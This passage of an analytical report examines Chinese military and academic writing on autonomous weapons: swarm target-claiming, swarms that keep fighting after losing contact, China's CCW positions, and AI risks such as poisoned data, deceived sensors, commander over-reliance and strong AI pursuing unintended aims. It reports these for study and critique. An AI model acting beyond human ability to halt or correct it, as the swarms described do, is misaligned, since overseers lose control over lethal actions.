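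Zhang Long and colleagues give no formula, but an invented example shows how a drone could claim a target. Suppose the target is worth 10 points. Drone A has an 80 percent chance of destroying it and would lose 3 points for fuel and risk, so its score is 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. Drone B has a 60 percent chance, but it is much closer and would lose 0.5 points, so its score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 and it claims the target. People chose the scoring rule in advance, but nobody chose drone B or the moment of the attack.

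The method could make a force harder to paralyse because no central post assigns every target. But the quality of human control then depends on the scoring rule and on who checks the list of targets. Zhang Long and colleagues do not mention a person confirming the list. They give examples of limits that concern movement and silence, but do not mention civilians.

Yuan and colleagues would accept this arrangement in air, missile and network defence. Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng, who wrote the February 2020 article that replaced "people in the loop" with "data in the loop", would probably accept it too. They would load strike plans into weapons beforehand or in real time, and let the weapons correct their own aim as they approach a moving target. A plan loaded beforehand could still contain a target that an officer had approved, so their proposals don't go as far as their slogan of replacing people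 with data.

The same page of PLA Daily carried a different view, so the newspaper's editors apparently did not enforce a strict line on the question in 2020. Zhao Guolin, Liang Nianfeng and Zhou Guangtao, writing about cyber and electronic warfare, still assumed that there were people in the loop and wanted AI to make them more effective. They recommended more autonomous learning for "soft" attacks such as jamming, and more interaction between people and machines in decisions about physical destruction.

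### When the radio link fails

Enemy jamming may cut the link between an officer and the machines. Someone has to decide before the battle whether the machines will then stop, return home or carry on.

Zhang Long and colleagues want units to be able to carry on without communicating with each other. Before the battle, every unit receives the same rules of engagement, plans and target descriptions, built into the parameters of its software. Units that later observe different parts of the battle should therefore reach similar conclusions. They also track nearby units with optical and infrared sensors. In one example, an attacking unit detects another unit climbing to lure the enemy and switching on its jammer. It infers that the feint has begun, dives around the enemy and strikes from the side.

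The paper's slogan for this method is that units lose contact without losing control, where "control" means that the group keeps acting together. An officer outside the group can neither approve the flank attack nor stop it. The method depends on the shared rules being right, because identical software is likely to make the same mistake in every unit at once.

Zhang Guangshan and Meng make the milder claim that other units can share information and keep up a basic cycle of understanding the battle if the enemy hits a command post. They do not say whether those units may open fire on their own authority.

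Nearly all these authors accept human control of a war's aims, which conflicts with letting weapons fight on after they lose their communications link. Yuan and colleagues reserve the decision to end combat for people, but a swarm without a link cannot receive a ceasefire order. A commander could reduce this danger by setting an expiry time for the swarm before launch. Zhang Long and colleagues do not list one among their examples of limits.

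### China's position at the UN

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. China's diplomats speak for the state, so their papers carry more authority than newspaper columns, but those papers don't show what the institute's engineers think.

China's position paper of April 2018 described lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly, as Lawfare points out. It covered only weapons that operate without human intervention during the entire task and that nobody can stop once they have started. A few days later, on 13 April, China's delegation called for a ban only on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) notes that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a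 contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A ban on use would still allow a country to develop and test such swarms, so the two actions do not strictly contradict each other.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

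- It carries enough force to kill.
- No person intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposed a ban on weapons with all five characteristics, which would prohibit very little. Few armies would want a weapon that kills regardless of target, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The ban would not cover a weapon that selected its targets carefully, even if nobody could stop it.

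China considers highly autonomous weapons acceptable if they are always under human control and people can suspend them at any time. It does not require a person to approve each strike, so a machine that chooses targets within limits would be acceptable if an officer could halt it. A swarm that keeps fighting after losing its communications link is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. It does not count as forbidden either, because it follows target descriptions and need not learn anything new, and so does not have all five of the required characteristics. Zhang Long and colleagues recommended roughly this kind of swarm four years later.

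China also asked governments to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons that attack equipment from those that attack people. This fits Yuan and colleagues' preference for automation in air and missile defence. China opposed general prohibitions, arguing that they could weaken legitimate defence, and wanted each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons.

China's November 2025 working paper (China 2025) endorses "people centered" military AI, compliance with humanitarian law, and a balance between security needs and humanitarian concerns. It also supports further expert talks under the CCW. It does not define human control or mention approval of individual strikes.

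On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to begin developing rules on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes an all-night session in which Russian objections blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. More than 100 states had wanted new law. The conference instead asked governments to develop, by consensus, an instrument that might not be legally binding. The Singapore broadcaster CNA, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

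CCW decisions need the consent of all 128 parties, so China must at least have been willing to let this mandate through, but that does not show whether it would have accepted the stronger one. The new instrument's effect will depend heavily on its definitions. If governments adopted China's five characteristics and required a weapon to have all five, even a binding ban would let armies build swarms that keep attacking after their officers have lost contact.

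## Which AI risks the authors see and which they leave out

Two articles on AI name the institute in their author notes, but neither is about war. One is a 2024 review of ways to test AI systems, written by four institute researchers, and the other is Li Deyi's January 2026 essay on human and machine intelligence. The essay's author note confirms Li's affiliation, which was unclear from older biographies. Only the review deals with a technical risk. The main sources on military risks are PLA Daily articles by writers whose units are unknown and two American surveys of Chinese publications.

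### Defects that testing can find

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *AI辅助的智能系统安全性测试技术* (roughly, "AI-assisted security testing for intelligent systems") that deep learning systems are widely used and that their security problems are becoming more obvious. They propose testing to find these defects, and they compare research on two steps: building a benchmark and generating individual test cases.

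Software that recognises vehicles in photographs, for example, could be tested against a benchmark of 10,000 labelled photographs with a required score. This measures how often the software fails on fairly ordinary pictures. A second program could then add fog, mud or strips of tape to the photographs until the software mistakes a bus for a tank, which helps to find failures outside the conditions the software learned from. But testing reveals only the defects that the test cases happen to trigger, and an enemy will look for the others.

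Chen and colleagues introduce this as a problem for the economy and society, so it is unclear whether they worry more about AI harming people or about AI losing battles. The same tests would help with both problems. Chen and colleagues presumably expected some military readers, because the Academy's National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Institute publishes the journal. CSET had also found that Chinese defence experts worried about the PLA's weak standards, testing and evaluation. The researchers were therefore working on a known military problem, whether or not the PLA uses their methods.

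### Unfamiliar battlefields, bad data and deception

In a May 2020 PLA Daily article, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei list five AI risks: competition, reliability, autonomy, diversification and proliferation. Under reliability, they argue that battlefields are complex and change quickly, so an AI system has to adapt to conditions it may not have met before. Having many AI systems on the battlefield makes it more complex, and conflicts between them can make each one more fragile and cause more accidents. These conflicts are harder to test for than fog or mud, because the PLA cannot use an enemy's AI systems in its exercises.

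Data is a weakness even without enemy interference. In *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found that PLA authors worried about having too little data. A likely reason is that the PLA last fought a major war in 1979 and has few records of real combat for software to learn from.

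An enemy can also corrupt the data. Xu and Yang point out that armies normally try to break into and damage each other's systems, and that algorithms based on big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data. Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan, also of unknown affiliation, made a similar argument in PLA Daily on 8 December 2026. They warn that a constantly updated map can make commanders feel they see everything, while deepfakes, polluted data and attempts to fool algorithms add to the fog of war. They recommend checking sources against each other and staying sceptical.

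Cross-checking works only if the sources can fail separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy can fool each of three sensors one time in ten. If the sensors are independent, the enemy fools all three one time in a thousand. If all three pass their data through the same recognition software, and the enemy has learned to fool that software one time in ten, their agreement is no more reliable than a single sensor's reading.

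In these passages the authors mainly fear defeat. Sun and Li expect a deceived commander to underestimate the enemy or misjudge the situation, and Xu and Yang mention accidents without saying who would be harmed. CSET did find authors who worried that untrustworthy AI would kill civilians or attack its own side.

### Commanders who trust the software

A contributor to PLA Daily argued on 5 November 2026 that uncertainty remains in command despite AI, and that it is now harder to see and present in every link of the chain of command.

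Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng describe a process that could have this effect, although they present it as progress. They think armies now have too much information, so algorithms should judge how reliable and recent each report is, rank the useful ones and screen out the rest. But if the software wrongly discards a report, the commander cannot notice the mistake. The RAND researchers found that PLA authors worried about "information cocoons", in which people see only a narrow selection of information and make worse decisions.

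Zhang and Meng also want commanders to stop looking for the single best plan. They propose that software list possible plans with their chances of success and their costs, and that the commander choose the most adaptable. This would show commanders some of the uncertainty. But an estimated 70 percent chance of success is only as reliable as the model that produced it, and the number looks the same whether the software has learned from a thousand similar battles or from none.

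The problem is older than current AI. On the same PLA Daily page as Xu and Yang's article, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang advised officers in 2020 not to use computer wargames to predict results. They argue that the outcomes of a complex battle vary randomly over a wide range, so even the average of many runs may be far from what happens. Correcting bad data or a bad model does not remove this randomness. Hu and Wang would use the games to explore a problem, with people making the command decisions while the computer handles movement and energy use. They say the most famous successful wargames took place before computers, and they count those for the battle of Midway among them. Midway is a questionable example because, by the usual account, the Japanese umpires refloated carriers that had been sunk in the game.

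Sun and Li are more concerned about software that quickly produces a plan that looks almost perfect. They think commanders can easily come to depend on it, and may even hand over final decisions about life and death. They want a person to act as the last "gate", stepping in immediately to take back the decision if the system's orders contradict the design of the operation. On 3 December 2026, a contributor to PLA Daily repeated the usual division of work between people and algorithms, and added that people bear final responsibility.

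This check stops a bad plan only if someone notices the error. A plan built on a false report can fit the design of the operation perfectly, and an officer who has seen the software get 99 plans right has little reason to spend an hour checking the hundredth. Sun and Li rely mostly on the commander's attitude. They do not propose, for example, a minimum review time or a test of how often officers catch planted errors.

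In a PLA Daily article of 21 June 2026, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao, whose affiliation is unknown, agree that more information can create new kinds of fog. But they warn commanders not to wait until everything is clear, because the chance to act may pass. Both points are sensible, but a commander who accepts them still does not know how much checking is enough.

In their 2020 article on risk, Xu and Yang wrote largely about relations between great powers, treated the loss of human supervision as a future possibility, and offered no remedy for any of their five risks. The late-2026 authors write about what happens inside a headquarters, and Sun and Li give advice on every danger they name. This change may be because PLA staffs now use AI software and have seen its problems, and Sun and Li do write that armies use AI widely. However, these are only a few opinion pieces, and the difference could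 also come from what the editors wanted in those weeks.

### War by mistake

Xu and Yang fear escalation more than any of the later authors. Besides their argument that speed makes striking first more tempting, they describe two ways AI could start a war. Swarms are relatively cheap and an army with many drones loses few soldiers, so a government may be more willing to fight. Drones and autonomous software also make it harder to tell scouting from attacking. An underwater drone near a naval base may be mapping the seabed, but the other side could take it for the start of an attack.

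The authors also fear proliferation. AI is hard for governments to track because it is mostly software and commercial developers keep improving it. Xu and Yang compare the spread of AI weapons over global networks to radioactive material scattered around the world, and they mention terrorists using drones. The comparison is only partly right, because software is much easier to copy than uranium, but a terrorist still needs a drone and explosives.

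These fears concern large-scale harm, including to the side that starts the war. Xu and Yang do not propose an agreement between the countries in an arms race, although that would be the obvious remedy.

Sun and Li instead see a risk of escalation in small units with too much freedom. They write that autonomous units without firm rules may pursue destruction for its own sake, break the rules of engagement, and even cross the "red lines" of war and political limits. They also fear that such units would scatter their fire and waste supplies. In their account, lack of control can therefore cause a defeat as well as a political disaster, but they do not mention civilians.

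As a remedy, they propose that commanders keep intervening, in moderation, in the main actions and at key points. On the same day, PLA Daily also published a proposal by Zhang Long and colleagues for units that keep fighting without communications, which would leave commanders unable to intervene in this way.

### Machines with aims of their own

In all of these cases, an AI system does the wrong thing because it is faulty, an enemy has fooled it, or people supervise it badly. Another risk is that an advanced system might pursue aims its makers did not intend. Chen and colleagues write about defects in deep-learning systems. Li Deyi does not raise the question of unintended aims, even when writing about machines that surpass people.

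In *智创未来，未来已来* ("Intelligence creates the future, and the future is here"), Li Deyi (2026) divides human history into three cognitive revolutions. Writing and education brought the first, and modern science brought the second. AI is now bringing the third, in which human and machine intelligence create things together. The English author note gives the institute's name as "Academy of Systems Engineering", another name to search for.

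Li argues that human and machine cognition are the same kind of thing because both rest on matter, energy, structure and time. A brain uses energy to keep itself in order, and a computer uses energy to run a clock that orders its operations. Li concludes that machines will surpass human intelligence as they have already surpassed human strength.

Much of the case rests on speed. Li estimates that a human life lasts about 3 billion seconds and that each step of human thought takes from a fraction of a second down to a millisecond. A machine's step, Li says, can be as short as a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. At a thousand steps a second, a person would complete 3 trillion steps in a lifetime, which such a machine would finish in three seconds. Li calls this 暴力思维, literally "violent thinking", but the phrase refers to brute force, not weapons. Li counts steps rather than thoughts and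 ignores the fact that billions of brain cells work at once.

Li's other main example is pi. People needed more than two thousand years to get from one correct decimal place to six, while computers went from 2,037 places in 1950 to a trillion by 2011. Li says nobody doubts those digits. But unlike a battle plan, pi has one correct value that mathematicians can check by different methods.

Li writes almost nothing about control in the essay. Li thinks that people's anxiety about AI reflects unease about themselves, and recommends developing machines that interact, learn and grow by themselves. China's 2022 paper for the UN talks lists learning beyond what people expected as one mark of an unacceptable weapon. This does not contradict Li, who is not discussing weapons, but it shows that an ability can be a research goal in one setting and a danger in another.

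*新一代人工智能十问* ("Ten questions on new-generation AI"), an undated list of questions by Li, comes closer to the subject. Its author note places Li at the Academy without naming an institute. Li asks whether robots, which will have no emotions or desires, would still have any drive to learn, or any goals in learning. The concern is that a machine might lack motivation. Li seems to assume that goals depend on desires, which is doubtful, since a chess program feels nothing and still works towards checkmate. Li also asks whether such robots have a "halting problem", a term from computing theory for whether a program will ever finish running. It does not refer to people switching the robot off.

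Other Chinese authors have discussed the danger openly. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues (2021) trace the risks of artificial general intelligence to models that people cannot explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. They propose assessing a system's capabilities, motives and behaviour. Their remedies include explainable models, technical standards, international cooperation and strict limits on the system's basic values. The article has no confirmed link to the institute, but it appeared in *Strategic Study of CAE*, a likely outlet for institute researchers.

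Liao Wei, Wang Xiangyu and Li Hongwei work in two PLA units in Xinjiang and at the Army Engineering University. In *人工智能在军事领域的应用综述* (2024), a review of military uses of AI, they support active development now. They also want strict control over military use of "strong" AI as the "singularity" approaches, usually understood as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, to prevent outcomes that are bad for humanity. The review appeared in the same journal and year as Chen and colleagues' article on testing, so a general ban probably doesn't explain Li Deyi's silence on the subject.

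### Two surveys with different answers

CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Its survey and RAND's seem to disagree about how much Chinese military authors worry.

| | CSET | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2024 | March 2026 |
| Period covered | January 2020 to December 2022 | January 2024 to July 2025 |
| Material | 130 journal articles, 59 of them studied closely | More than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals, plus officers' statements and press coverage |
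| Main question | What stands in the way of military AI in China? | How does the PLA want to use AI in kill chains and logistics? |
| Escalation | A concern for some authors | Little attention |
| Control of AI | Many authors doubt that systems are trustworthy | Little attention to uncontrolled AI |

Sam Bresnick, who wrote the CSET survey, searched a large Chinese journal database by keyword, removed irrelevant results and read the remaining 130 articles in full. Bresnick closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding military AI. Of these, 20 were by PLA affiliates, 16 came from the defence industry and 12 were by academics at civilian universities. The other 11 came from elsewhere or gave no affiliation.

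The other 71 articles did not discuss such obstacles. Bresnick found real distrust, but mainly in articles selected because they discuss problems. Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of shortcomings, because openly criticising the PLA can damage an author's career. That is reasonable, although an author who recommends better sensors may not think the current ones are bad.

The RAND researchers looked mainly for ways the PLA hopes to use AI. They still found many worries about scarce data, inadequate algorithms, commanders who know too little about AI, hidden backdoors in software, and enemies with AI of their own, all of which could make the PLA lose. They found little about uncontrolled AI, escalation, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, where the harm could reach far beyond one battle. They took these four subjects from problems that Western authors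 often discuss, so a Chinese author who divides up the subject differently could score badly on them.

Differences in the samples could explain much of the disagreement. CSET's sample includes civilian academics, who have more freedom to write about strategic stability than an engineer reporting on a targeting algorithm. The dates also matter. In March 2025 Xi told the PLA to speed up developing "new quality combat power", which officers connect with AI. An author writing after that had more reason to stress what AI can do. Bresnick had already warned that a tightening political system could make dissent harder to publish.

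The surveys may also have found much the same thing and described it differently. If six in every hundred articles discussed escalation, one researcher could correctly write that Chinese experts are worried about it, and another that they pay it little attention. Liao and colleagues' article falls within the period RAND studied, but a few such articles would not change RAND's finding. To find out whether concern declined, someone would have to count the same risks in the same journals for both periods.

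If these risks are missing from published work, that would still be weak evidence of what people think, because secrecy and political supervision affect what PLA authors can publish. An article's subject also limits what it covers. Li Deyi's essay has nothing about war, but that doesn't show that researchers at a military institute never think about it. The omission wouldn't be evidence of secret concern either, since some authors may not have considered these risks. The RAND researchers suggest discussing the missing subjects in official or unofficial talks between the United States and China. Chinese participants might say more there than in journals, though they would be speaking to a rival.
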